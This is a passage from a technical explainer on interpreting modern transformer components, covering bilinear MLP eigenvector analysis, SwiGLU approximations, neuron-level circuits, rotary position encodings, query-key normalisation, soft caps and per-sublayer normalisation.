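$$m(x) = \sum_n \left(w_n^{\text{gate}} \cdot x\right)\left(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x\right) w_n^{\text{out}}$$

The bilinear layer's log-perplexity of 1.648 beat both ReLU and GELU and came close to SwiGLU. The layer is especially useful to analysts because they can read its behaviour from the weights without running any text through it. Lee Sharkey pointed this out in 2023, and Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) turned it into a method in *Weight-based Decomposition*.

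Choose a direction $u$ in the output, for example the row of $W_U$ for one word. The layer's output along $u$ is

$$u \cdot m(x) = \sum_n \left(u \cdot w_n^{\text{out}}\right)\left(w_n^{\text{gate}} \cdot x\right)\left(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x\right) = x^T B\, x, \qquad B = \sum_n \left(u \cdot w_n^{\text{out}}\right) w_n^{\text{gate}} \left(w_n^{\text{in}}\right)^T$$

This is a quadratic form, a matrix with the same vector on both sides. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $Q = \tfrac12(B + B^T)$ and an antisymmetric part $K = \tfrac12(B - B^T)$, for which $K^T = -K$. The number $x^T K x$ equals its own transpose, so

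$$x^T K x = \left(x^T K x\right)^T = x^T K^T x = -x^T K x$$

and it must be zero. Only $Q$ matters. A symmetric matrix always has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length one, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and in terms of these

$$u \cdot m(x) = x^T Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i \left(v_i \cdot x\right)^2$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is an input pattern. The more strongly the stream $x$ matches $v_i$, the more the layer pushes the output along $u$, upwards if $\lambda_i$ is positive and downwards if it is negative. The patterns contribute separately, with no cross terms, and sorting them by the magnitude of $\lambda_i$ shows which ones matter. Because the match is squared, $x$ and $-x$ have the same effect.

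### An example with two neurons

Take a layer with two input dimensions and two neurons, both of which write one unit along $u$:

- Neuron 1 has $w^{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$ and $w^{\text{in}} = (1, 2)$, so it computes $x_1(x_1 + 2x_2)$.
- Neuron 2 has $w^{\text{gate}} = (0, 1)$ and $w^{\text{in}} = (2, 1)$, so it computes $x_2(2x_1 + x_2)$.

Their sum is $x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, and the symmetric matrix is

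$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 3,\; v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad \lambda_2 = -1,\; v_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1)$$

The layer pushes the output up when the two inputs agree and down when they disagree.

| Input $x$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | $3(v_1 \cdot x)^2 - (v_2 \cdot x)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 − 0 |
| $(1, -1)$ | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 − 2 |
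| $(2, 1)$ | 8 | 5 | 13 | 13.5 − 0.5 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 − 0 |

Neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$ is a reading direction of either neuron. Someone studying the neurons separately would have to interpret four vectors and then work out that together they compare the two inputs.

### Images and a small language model

The workshop paper and the longer *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), tested the method on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. They set $u$ to each digit's output direction in turn and displayed the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The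 strongest eigenvectors were similar across networks trained from different random initializations, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

The best test of this method was a public challenge with a known answer, in which researchers had to work out how a classifier labelled images. The hidden rule was similarity to a particular image of a "1" or to its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found a single large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target. They found this eigenvector from the weights, without using any data. However, the method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

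The language results begin with a one-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. The 2021 expansion had to stop at the MLP, but a bilinear MLP lets it continue, because a quadratic form distributes over pairs. If the stream is a sum of parts, $x = \sum_c x_c$, then

$$x^T Q\, x = \sum_{c,\,c'} x_c^T\, Q\, x_{c'}$$

If one part is a token that an attention head fetched and the other is the current token, the resulting term depends jointly on the earlier token, the current token and the next token. The two tables of the attention-only model could not represent this dependence. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights for predicting a quotation mark were for a verb of speaking followed by a comma or a colon.

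The expansion doesn't extend to deep models because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. Even with its attention patterns frozen, a model with $L$ bilinear layers computes a polynomial of degree $2^L$, or 4,096 for 12 layers. Pearce and colleagues therefore analyze larger models one layer at a time, taking $u$ from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

In a six-layer model trained on the same stories, Pearce and colleagues found a feature that fires on words like "not" in negative contexts and promotes words like "good". It has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Having one positive and one negative eigenvalue lets a quadratic layer detect when two properties occur together. If $s$ measures sentiment and $t$ measures negation, then $(s + t)^2 - (s - t)^2 = 4st$. Sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their effects cancel. When the feature was active,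 the strength predicted from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual strength. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit.

They also checked features in bulk, including in two bilinear models of 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. Most features had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation from just two eigenvectors. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. When they trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. The eigenvectors seem to match well-trained features but are uninformative about poorly trained ones, so anyone using the method has to trust the autoencoder first. Eigenvectors are also perpendicular by construction, while the patterns a model uses need not be.

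### Can a useful model be bilinear?

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and SwiGLU versions of a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU version 1.321. SwiGLU also needed 6% less data to reach the same loss. After the same amount of computing time, their losses were nearly equal (1.337 and 1.336), because a bilinear layer requires slightly less computation.

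They also converted TinyLlama, an existing SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters. Swish can be written with a parameter $\beta$, as $\text{Swish}_\beta(a) = a\,\sigma(\beta a)$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary function, and lowering it to $\beta = 0$ gives $a/2$, which makes the layer bilinear. In the workshop paper, they set $\beta$ to zero at once or lowered it gradually during further training, and both methods ended at the same loss. The bilinear model had a validation loss of 2.450 after 105 million tokens and 2.354 after 500 million, when it was still improving. The unmodified model, tuned on the same kind of text for comparison, reached 2.294 and stopped improving. The later paper reports a gap of about 0.05, so the bilinear model gives the right next token about 5% less probability on average.

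That is a small sacrifice for a model whose MLPs can be read from the weights. But 500 million tokens is enough training to reorganize the model, and Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may alter its knowledge and circuits unpredictably. They recommend using the converted model itself rather than treating it as a guide to the original.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, try to remove the remaining performance gap by changing the gate. Their function, with the settings they use, is

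$$\sigma_{\text{SQS}}(a) = \frac{a - 0.01\,\text{sgn}(a)}{1 + 0.5\,|a|}$$

where $\text{sgn}(a)$ is 1 or −1 according to the sign of $a$. It is nearly linear for small readings and levels off towards 2 or −2 for large ones, so the activation can't grow as fast as a square. Because the function keeps the sign of $a$, the layer still treats $x$ and $-x$ alike, as a bilinear layer does. It is no longer exactly quadratic, so the eigenvectors become approximations.

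On the two image tasks, the strongest eigenvectors had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. In Abohwo and Mosen's table, their function ended with a loss of 0.083 on handwritten digits, worse than SwiGLU (0.073) and GELU gates (0.068) but better than the bilinear layer (0.143), although they write that it had the lowest loss. On children's stories, in a four-layer model only 128 dimensions wide, it had the lowest loss, at 1.9020 against 1.9042 for SwiGLU and 1.9065 for bilinear. These losses are so similar that there was almost no gap to close. The idea is promising on images, but they didn't examine eigenvectors in the language model, where it would matter.

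### What the eigenvectors miss in a SwiGLU model

Most models that people want to understand use SwiGLU as it is, so how much does the bilinear picture lose? One can work out the missing part exactly. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) includes a short proof that a SwiGLU neuron with equal readings, added to its own output for the negated input, gives exactly the square of the reading. The same cancellation works when the two readings differ, because $\sigma(a) + \sigma(-a) = 1$. Splitting $\sigma(a)$ into a constant half and a remainder gives

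$$\text{Swish}(a)\, b = \tfrac12\, ab + \tfrac12\, ab \tanh\left(\tfrac{a}{2}\right)$$

The term $\tfrac12 ab$ is half the output of a bilinear neuron, and TinyLlama's neurons reduce to it at $\beta = 0$. The eigenvectors describe this term exactly. The other term changes sign when $x$ does, so no quadratic form can represent any part of it.

For strong readings the two terms are the same size, so they either add up or cancel. With Swish gates and the input $(4, 4)$, the layer in the worked example outputs 94.3, close to the bilinear value of 96. For $(-4, -4)$ the bilinear value is again 96, but the gates are nearly shut and the true output is 1.7. The eigenvectors therefore identify the right pattern only up to sign. Dropping the nonlinearity also makes the gate and the other reading interchangeable, since $ab = ba$, so conditional enrichment and proportional change neurons become the same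 class.

*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) points out that a layer with ReLU gates is piecewise quadratic. While no gate opens or closes, the layer is exactly a quadratic form that includes only the neurons with open gates. An analyst could build $Q$ from the open neurons for a given text, and this should be nearly right for SwiGLU too when few gates are close to zero. But $Q$ would then depend on the text, which loses the method's main advantage of having one matrix for all texts.

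Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, calculate the quadratic function that best fits a given MLP, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution. Their quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. They also derived formulas for gated layers but didn't test them, and they left transformers to future work, so the result doesn't show how well quadratics would fit Llama's MLPs. Even for digits, the exact solution under realistic assumptions about the inputs took too much computation, so they started from a simpler case and finished with ordinary training.

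The step from bilinear layers to real SwiGLU models therefore depends on the TinyLlama conversion, which shows that a bilinear model can do nearly as well, but not that the original was nearly bilinear. Testing whether the original was nearly bilinear seems to need little compute. One could run each MLP in a Llama model on its real inputs and again on the same inputs negated. Half the sum of the two outputs is the part that the eigenvectors describe, and half the difference is the part they miss. If the first part made up most of the output in some layers, an analyst could use the method there with some confidence.

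### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons work as well as autoencoder features as building blocks for circuits, even though the weights of gated neurons can be hard to read. Many researchers have moved to sparse autoencoders or transcoders partly because they doubted neurons in general.

They used Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark on subject-verb agreement. The model gets an unfinished sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the score is how much it prefers "have" to "has". The benchmark has four sentence templates, each with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs. They scored each unit for its influence, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set all other units of that type to their averages. If a circuit is good, the model keeps its preference when only the circuit remains and loses it when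 the circuit is removed.

Earlier comparisons were arguably unfair to neurons because they treated each coordinate of the MLP's output vector, after the multiplication by the writing directions, as a neuron. Nothing in the network singles out those coordinates. Using the activations themselves, one per neuron, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other reason was the scoring method. The standard one averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, which is slow and noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It treats the attention patterns, the divisor in the normalisation, and the factor $\sigma(a)$ in each gate as constants. A SwiGLU neuron then becomes a constant times $ab$, which is a bilinear neuron. The gradient credits both $a$ and $b$ with the full product, doubling the total, so RelP halves the credit at every multiplication.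 With RelP, about 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token position, gave nearly perfect scores. That was as sparse as the circuits from autoencoder features, and results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B agreed.

RelP halves credit by convention, so if an early head opens a neuron's gate and a different head supplies the other reading, both get equal credit regardless of how much each contributed compared with a normal text. Finding out which reading carried the information requires patching the two separately.

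Arora and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned version for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Anthropic researchers had earlier traced with transcoders. Using RelP, Arora's team identified 257 neurons. From these, they hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and the 23 fell into the same six groups as in the transcoder study, among them "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

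This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons controls these answers. It is weaker evidence that people can understand the set, since the explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues say there are too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The agreement benchmark is also simple and templated. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the features in MLP layers are nearly as interpretable as those found by sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may help MLPs pack in more features while staying sparse, but they tested only gated models, so they have no ungated comparison to support this.

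### Assumption 4 after gating

Assumption 4 is false for nearly all current open models, including mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are gated MLPs. Gating complicates only how a neuron reads from the residual stream. The neuron still adds a single number times a single writing direction to the stream, so its contribution to the logits is as easy to compute as in GPT-2, and a circuit can still use it as a unit.

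Path expansion also works with frozen gates. If every gate is fixed at its value on one text, the neuron is exactly linear in the other reading. But freezing the gates hides any component that acts by opening or closing them, much as freezing attention patterns hides everything that happens in the QK circuit. An earlier head can affect a neuron through the gate or through the other reading, so reporting only that the head "feeds" the neuron leaves out which.

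An analyst can no longer tell what a neuron detects by looking at one vector. In a bilinear model, the eigenvectors more than make up for this, because they describe the whole layer and can be computed without data. For Llama, Qwen and Gemma, nobody seems to have measured how much of an MLP layer its eigenvectors describe, so for now it is safer to treat an eigenvector as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model.

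## Attention scores with rotary positions, normalised queries and keys, and soft caps

The QK circuit describes how an attention head scores a pair of positions. In the 2021 framework, the score uses the same matrix $W_{QK}$ for every text and every distance between the positions. Rotary positions make the matrix depend on distance, query-key normalisation rescales the query and key vectors, and soft caps compress large scores. Gemma models also rescale what each layer writes to the residual stream, which weakens the assumption that layer outputs simply add.

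Analysts mostly handle these changes the way Elhage and colleagues handled layer normalisation, by holding the inconvenient quantity constant for each input. This is exact for some questions, but for others the error can be half the size of the effect or more.

### One QK matrix per distance

GPT-2 learns a vector $p_i$ for every position and adds it to the token's embedding, so the residual stream starts as $x_i = W_E t_i + p_i$. A head can then use position like any other content in the stream, matching on it through the QK circuit or copying it to another token through the OV circuit.

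Rotary models keep position out of the stream. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as a point in a plane, and turn it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $m$ turns by $g_m = \theta^{-2(m-1)/d_{\text{head}}}$ radians per token, so the first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) and the last by roughly $1/\theta$. The base $\theta$ was originally 10,000, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. Write $R$ for the matrix that turns every pair by one token's worth. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$) as

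$$(R^i q_i) \cdot (R^j k_j) = q_i^T R^{\,j-i}\, k_j$$

Only the distance $\Delta = i - j$ matters, because turning both vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. The head therefore has one QK matrix for each distance:

$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = W_Q^T R^{-\Delta}\, W_K$$

A context of 8,000 tokens gives 8,000 matrices, but they all come from a small set. Let $a_m, a_m'$ be the two rows of $W_Q$ for pair $m$ and $b_m, b_m'$ the two rows of $W_K$, all written as column vectors. Multiplying out the rotation gives

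$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = \sum_m \Big[\cos(\Delta g_m)\,\big(a_m b_m^T + a_m' b_m'^T\big) + \sin(\Delta g_m)\,\big(a_m b_m'^T - a_m' b_m^T\big)\Big]$$

Each attention head in Llama 3 8B has 64 pairs of rotary dimensions, so 128 fixed matrices, each of rank at most two, describe its attention score at every distance.

For two tokens a known distance apart, the attention score is an exact bilinear form if the analyst includes the rotation for that distance. Leaving the rotation out causes an error. In a rotary model, the product $W_Q^T W_K$ that analysts compute for GPT-2 is the matrix for distance zero, which describes how strongly a token attends to itself.

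*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how much each head's $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ changes with distance, using only the weights. Its measure, $\rho$, is the squared size of the difference between $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ and $W_{QK}(0)$, divided by the squared size of $W_{QK}(0)$ and averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on any of those distances, and the GPT-2 formula is exact for them. A large $\rho$ means only that the head could use position, since the residual stream may never contain the directions that the rotation affects.

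### Previous-token heads

A previous-token head in a rotary model can work with hardly any information about the tokens. Suppose that the head produces the same key $k$ at every position, and that its query is always that key turned back by one step, $R^{-1}k$. The score at distance $\Delta$ is then

$$\sum_m |k_m|^2 \cos\big((\Delta - 1)\, g_m\big)$$

where $|k_m|$ is the length of pair $m$. Every term is largest at $\Delta = 1$. Fast pairs make the peak sharp, but a single pair is not enough. With only the fastest one, the token seven places back gets 96% of the top score, because six radians is nearly a full turn. Spreading the key equally over the three fastest pairs of a 256-dimensional head with $\theta = 10{,}000$ cuts this to 73%, and more pairs cut it further.

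Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that closely resemble this construction. In the first layer, head 8 attends to the previous token and head 5 to its own position, and both put unusually large values in the fast pairs. They proved that a head with no position encoding can't learn either pattern, because in a text that repeats a single token all the keys are the same, so the head has to spread its attention evenly.

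In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that attend at a fixed offset in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 500 long prompts through each model and kept the heads that gave at least 10% of their attention, on average, to one offset between zero and four tokens. On prompts of random tokens, most of these heads still gave that offset more than half the attention they usually gave it. Before the rotation, the heads' queries, keys or both were nearly identical across tokens, with over 90% of their squared size along one direction on average. In the first layer, the researchers traced this to token embeddings that share a common direction in Gemma and Llama, and to large bias vectors in Qwen2.5.

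The token-by-token QK table is therefore a poor guide to what these heads do. Its entries vary little, so ranking them means interpreting small residual differences. A plot of the score against distance for an average query and key is more useful.

Some heads need both fast and slow rotary pairs. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe only if it is the previous token. The head uses fast pairs to find that position. It also uses a band of slow pairs, which they believe sends its attention to the start of the text when there is no apostrophe there.

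### Induction heads

An induction head, by contrast, must match the current token against the token before each earlier position, whether the match is ten tokens back or a thousand. It should therefore use rotary pairs that turn very little. In Llama 3 8B, 24 of the 64 pairs turn by less than 0.3 radians over 1,000 tokens. If a query and key line up at distance zero, their score in such a pair falls by less than 5% over that distance.

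Bento's results fit this account. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a lower $\rho$ had higher induction scores on repeated random sequences, with rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7% of $\rho$ values in TinyLlama and in the lowest 30% in Mistral 7B.

However, a low $\rho$ is low only relative to the rest of the model. Bento also applied YaRN, a method that stretches the rotations to extend a model's context, to Mistral 7B. On 512-token texts, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.63 to 12.92 when YaRN was applied only to the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$, and to 19.37 when it was applied to every head. Including the other half more than doubled the increase, which suggests that at least some of those heads also respond to position. For a head near the middle of the ranking,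 it is safer to use the matrix for the actual distance.

The usual induction mechanism, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys, carries over to rotary models. GPT-2 also has a second mechanism, which relies on position vectors. Olsson and colleagues describe an earlier head that attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position vectors to the current position. The induction head then uses these vectors in its query, shifted forward by one token, to attend to the token after each copy. This mechanism doesn't carry over because a rotary model doesn't start with position vectors to copy, though it could in principle work out a token's position and write it into the stream.

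In GPT-2, an analyst can patch the position part of the residual stream to see whether a head depends on it. In a rotary model, the analyst has to change the rotation angles instead. A key patched from one position to another should be copied before the rotation, since otherwise it keeps the rotation from its old position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention scores through pairs of features, and notes that rotary scores contain information missing from the stream. In one of its examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because Sally appeared earlier. If the text had named two aunts, position would probably help the model pick the more recent one, but the paper does not explain that part of the mechanism.

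Barbero and colleagues proposed leaving the slowest pairs unrotated, so that matching on content doesn't degrade with distance. On Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, rotating the fastest 75% of pairs gave slightly lower perplexity than rotating them all (4.441 against 4.463 on Wikipedia text), while rotating only 25% was worse (4.530). Google DeepMind reports that the global layers of Gemma 4 rotate only 25%, but those layers cover far longer contexts than the 8,000 tokens in the experiment. Leaving the other 75% unrotated helps analysts, because one fixed matrix describes that part of the query and key exactly at any distance.

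### Rescaled queries and keys

Without normalisation, a score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. Both lengths can grow during training until the softmax gives nearly all its weight to one position, which makes training unstable. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) replaced the product with the cosine, multiplied by one learned number. Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 use a variant that divides each vector by its root mean square and then multiplies it, entry by entry, by learned gains $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$:

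$$\hat q_i = \gamma_q \odot \frac{q_i}{\text{rms}(q_i)}, \qquad \hat k_j = \gamma_k \odot \frac{k_j}{\text{rms}(k_j)}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\hat q_i^T R^{\,j-i}\, \hat k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

If the gains are all one, a head of size 256 has queries and keys of length $\sqrt{256} = 16$. Their dot product is at most $16 \times 16 = 256$, so after dividing by 16 the score is at most 16. Larger gains raise this limit. In the models of *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), every gain starts at 2, which would allow a score of 64 in a head of this size. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the largest score grew slowly during training and then levelled off, and attributes the growth to the gains.

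A limit of 16 hardly restricts a large head. If one position scores 16 and 1,000 others score zero, the first gets 99.99% of the attention. With gains of one, scores in a head of size 64 can reach only 8, which would give the first position 75%.

Normalising queries and keys removes their lengths, which ordinary heads use. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, point out that a longer query sharpens the whole attention pattern, while a longer key makes its token stand out to many queries. To test how much key length matters, they swapped key lengths between texts in models with 190 million parameters, keeping the keys' directions the same. The loss rose by 0.188 in the model with standard attention and by 0.00012 in the one with normalised queries and keys.

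For an analyst, the important change is that the strength of a match now depends on everything else in the vector. Take a query that points exactly along one direction, and three keys with the same component of size 3 along it but different amounts of unrelated content at right angles to it:

| Matching part of the key | Unrelated part | Cosine | Score (head size 256, gains of one) |
|---|---|---|---|
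| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.32 | 5.1 |

An ordinary head gives all three keys the same score, but a normalised head gives the first about 56,000 times as much attention as the third because the third key is longer. An earlier component can therefore reduce a head's attention to a position by writing something there that is irrelevant to the query but lengthens the key. $W_{QK}$ doesn't show this form of key composition.

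The usual fix is to record the root mean squares of the query and key and treat them as constants. The score is then bilinear again, and its parts add up exactly for the text at hand. But this can give wrong predictions about the effect of removing part of a key or query. For the third key, it predicts that removing the unrelated part would leave the score at 5.1, whereas the score would rise to 16. The prediction is close if the removed part is a small share of the key. Nobody seems to have measured the typical error in Gemma or Qwen.

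In the first layer, the residual stream contains only the token's embedding, so each key's length depends on the token alone. An analyst can therefore compute an exact table of attention scores for each distance without running the model on any text, by normalising the queries and keys of the whole vocabulary once and applying the gains. Without the normalisation, the table ranks tokens with long keys too high.

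The usual analysis of the OV circuit needs no changes for most of these models. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that query-key normalisation in models such as Gemma 3 does not change the value vectors or output matrices. Gemma 4's global layers are an exception because they also rescale their values.

### Soft caps on attention scores

Gemma 2 controls large scores differently. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), it passes every attention score through

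$$s \;\to\; 50 \tanh\left(\frac{s}{50}\right)$$

which keeps the result between −50 and 50.

| Raw score | Capped score | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 0.07 |

The cap shrinks the gaps between scores but preserves their order, so the QK circuit still gives the right ranking of positions. If one position has a raw score of 100 and 8,000 others each have 50, the first gets practically all the attention without the cap and about 76% with it.

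Analysts can again record the ratio of the capped score to the raw one, 0.482 for a raw score of 100, and apply it to each part. The parts then add up to the capped score, but they exaggerate the effect of changing the raw score. Adding 10 to that raw score raises the capped score by 0.6, while the recorded ratio predicts 4.8. The slope of the cap at that score predicts 0.7, so it is a much better guide to small changes. Below a raw score of about 20 the cap lowers the score by at most 5%, so the simplest precaution is to check how large the raw scores are. There seem to be no published measurements for this cap, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that query-key normalisation replaced it in the next generation.

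### The cap on the final logits

Gemma 2 applies the same function to its final logits, with a limit of 30 instead of 50. The function preserves the order of the logits, so the most likely next word stays the same, but contributions to a word's logit no longer add linearly. Suppose that a word has a raw logit of 30 and that two heads each add 6. The capped logit is 22.8 with neither head, 25.0 with one and 26.6 with both. Whichever head is added first raises the capped logit by 2.2, and the other raises it by only 1.6, though both add the same amount to the raw logit.

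An analyst can avoid this by working with the raw logits, where the contributions add as they do in other models. Raw logits rank words exactly as the capped logits do, but they give misleading probabilities. A word with a raw logit of 42 is about 400 times as likely as one with 36 without the cap, but less than 5 times as likely with it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much this cap disturbs a common approximation. The approximation predicts the effect of copying part of the last residual stream from one input to another by multiplying the change in the stream by the gradient of the output. They used it to predict the largest effect that any single direction could have on the choice between two answers. The median error was 2.1% to 5.6% across the models without a cap, and 28% in Gemma 2. The raw logits of the answers in Gemma 2 were typically about 1.4 times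 the cap, where the cap's slope is only 0.22.

They then removed the cap without changing the weights or hidden states. On three of five measures of how well the approximation worked, Gemma 2 moved into the range of the other models, and on the other two most of the gap closed. This evidence is unusually clean because the comparison is within a single model, and it supports doing attribution on Gemma 2's raw logits and then applying the cap to see what the result means for the probabilities.

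### Normalisation after each sublayer

In GPT-2 and Llama, an attention layer adds the sum of its head outputs to the stream. Gemma 2, 3 and 4 first normalise that sum. Writing $a_h$ for the output of head $h$ at one position, the layer adds

$$\gamma \odot \frac{\sum_h a_h}{\text{rms}\big(\sum_h a_h\big)}$$

where $\gamma$ is a vector of learned gains. Gemma does the same after each MLP. Every head's contribution is divided by a number that depends on all the heads in the layer.

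For example, suppose a layer has two heads whose outputs are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5. With gains of one, the layer rescales it to a fixed length $L$, so the heads contribute vectors of length $0.6L$ and $0.8L$. If an analyst replaces the second head's output with zeros, the length of the first head's contribution rises to $L$, an increase of two thirds, although its output hasn't changed.

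When a head in Gemma is ablated, the remaining heads in its layer seem to compensate, which can be mistaken for backup behaviour like that of the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Some of this apparent compensation comes from the change in the normalisation divisor. The analyst can rerun the ablation with the divisor held at its original value, so that any remaining compensation comes from other parts of the model.

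Dividing by the recorded root mean square splits the layer's output exactly among its heads for a given text, but it can mispredict the effect of ablating a head, by an amount that depends on that head's share of the total. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 16 heads per layer, removing one head would increase the others' outputs by 3.3% if all the heads wrote vectors of equal length at right angles. The error becomes serious when one head dominates the layer, or when heads largely cancel out, as the IOI circuit's name movers and negative name movers partly do.

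The gains $\gamma$ are fixed, so they can be multiplied into the weights. The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* does this for layer 13 of a Gemma 2 model, using the gains of the normalisations before and after attention. The resulting tables can show which directions a head matches and writes, but the actual strengths depend on the text because the normalisation divisors do.

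### How large the error is in GPT-2

The best measurement of the error from freezing normalisation comes from GPT-2 small, which normalises only before each read from the residual stream. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of calculating each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. The standard shortcut holds the final normalisation at its recorded value. The other method subtracts the head's output from the last residual stream and recomputes the normalisation. Over 1,000 sequences, the two results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect.

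A single division can cause an error this large because removing a head changes the divisor, which also scales the contributions of everything else. If the rest of the model gives a word a logit of 20, a 0.5% change in the divisor moves that logit by 0.1, which may be as much as the head contributes. The error should be smaller for the difference between two similar logits, such as those for "Mary" and "John" in the IOI task, because the divisor scales both. The 49% figure therefore probably overstates the problem for many circuit studies.

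Baroni and colleagues also removed the normalisation by fine-tuning GPT-2 models while replacing the divisors with constants, one normalisation layer at a time. In the resulting models the two calculations agree exactly, and the loss on text like GPT-2's training data was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, made extremely overconfident predictions on a few unusual sequences. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that uses gradients, did not become more accurate, so most of its error seems to come from elsewhere in the network.

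Gemma has an extra division in every sublayer, and apparently no one has measured the error this adds for single heads. The GPT-2 comparison would be easy to repeat on Gemma. For each head, one would calculate the layer's output without that head, once with the recorded divisor and once with a recomputed one.

### Assumptions 6 and 1

Assumption 6, the fixed bilinear score, is false for every model in the table except GPT-2 small. Rotary positions alone cause little difficulty, because the score is exactly bilinear at any fixed distance between query and key. This makes Llama 3 the easiest of the newer models for QK analysis. In Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the QK circuit still determines which directions match, but explaining why a head attended to one position rather than another also requires the lengths of the keys at both. Gemma 2 doesn't normalise queries and keys, but its soft cap compresses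 large scores, so its QK circuit ranks positions correctly but can exaggerate the gaps between their scores.

Assumption 1, that outputs add, holds for whole layers in all these models, up to the normalisation before the logits. It also holds for individual heads in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma, where the attention layer is the smallest unit that adds its own vector. Path expansion with recorded divisors still exactly describes one run of the model, but it does not reliably predict the effects of an ablation. In Gemma, a claim that a head matters should rest on an ablation in which the model recomputes its normalisations.

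## Layers that see only a sliding window

Normalisation and soft caps change how a head weights earlier tokens. A sliding window stops the head from attending to most of them, which breaks assumption 7, that every layer can attend to every earlier token.

A local layer attends only to the current token and the $w$ tokens before it, while a global layer attends to the whole context. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *RATTENTION*, write a local layer by starting the sum over positions at $i-w$ instead of at the first token. In the notation used here, a head's output becomes

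$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j=\max(1,\,i-w)}^{i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

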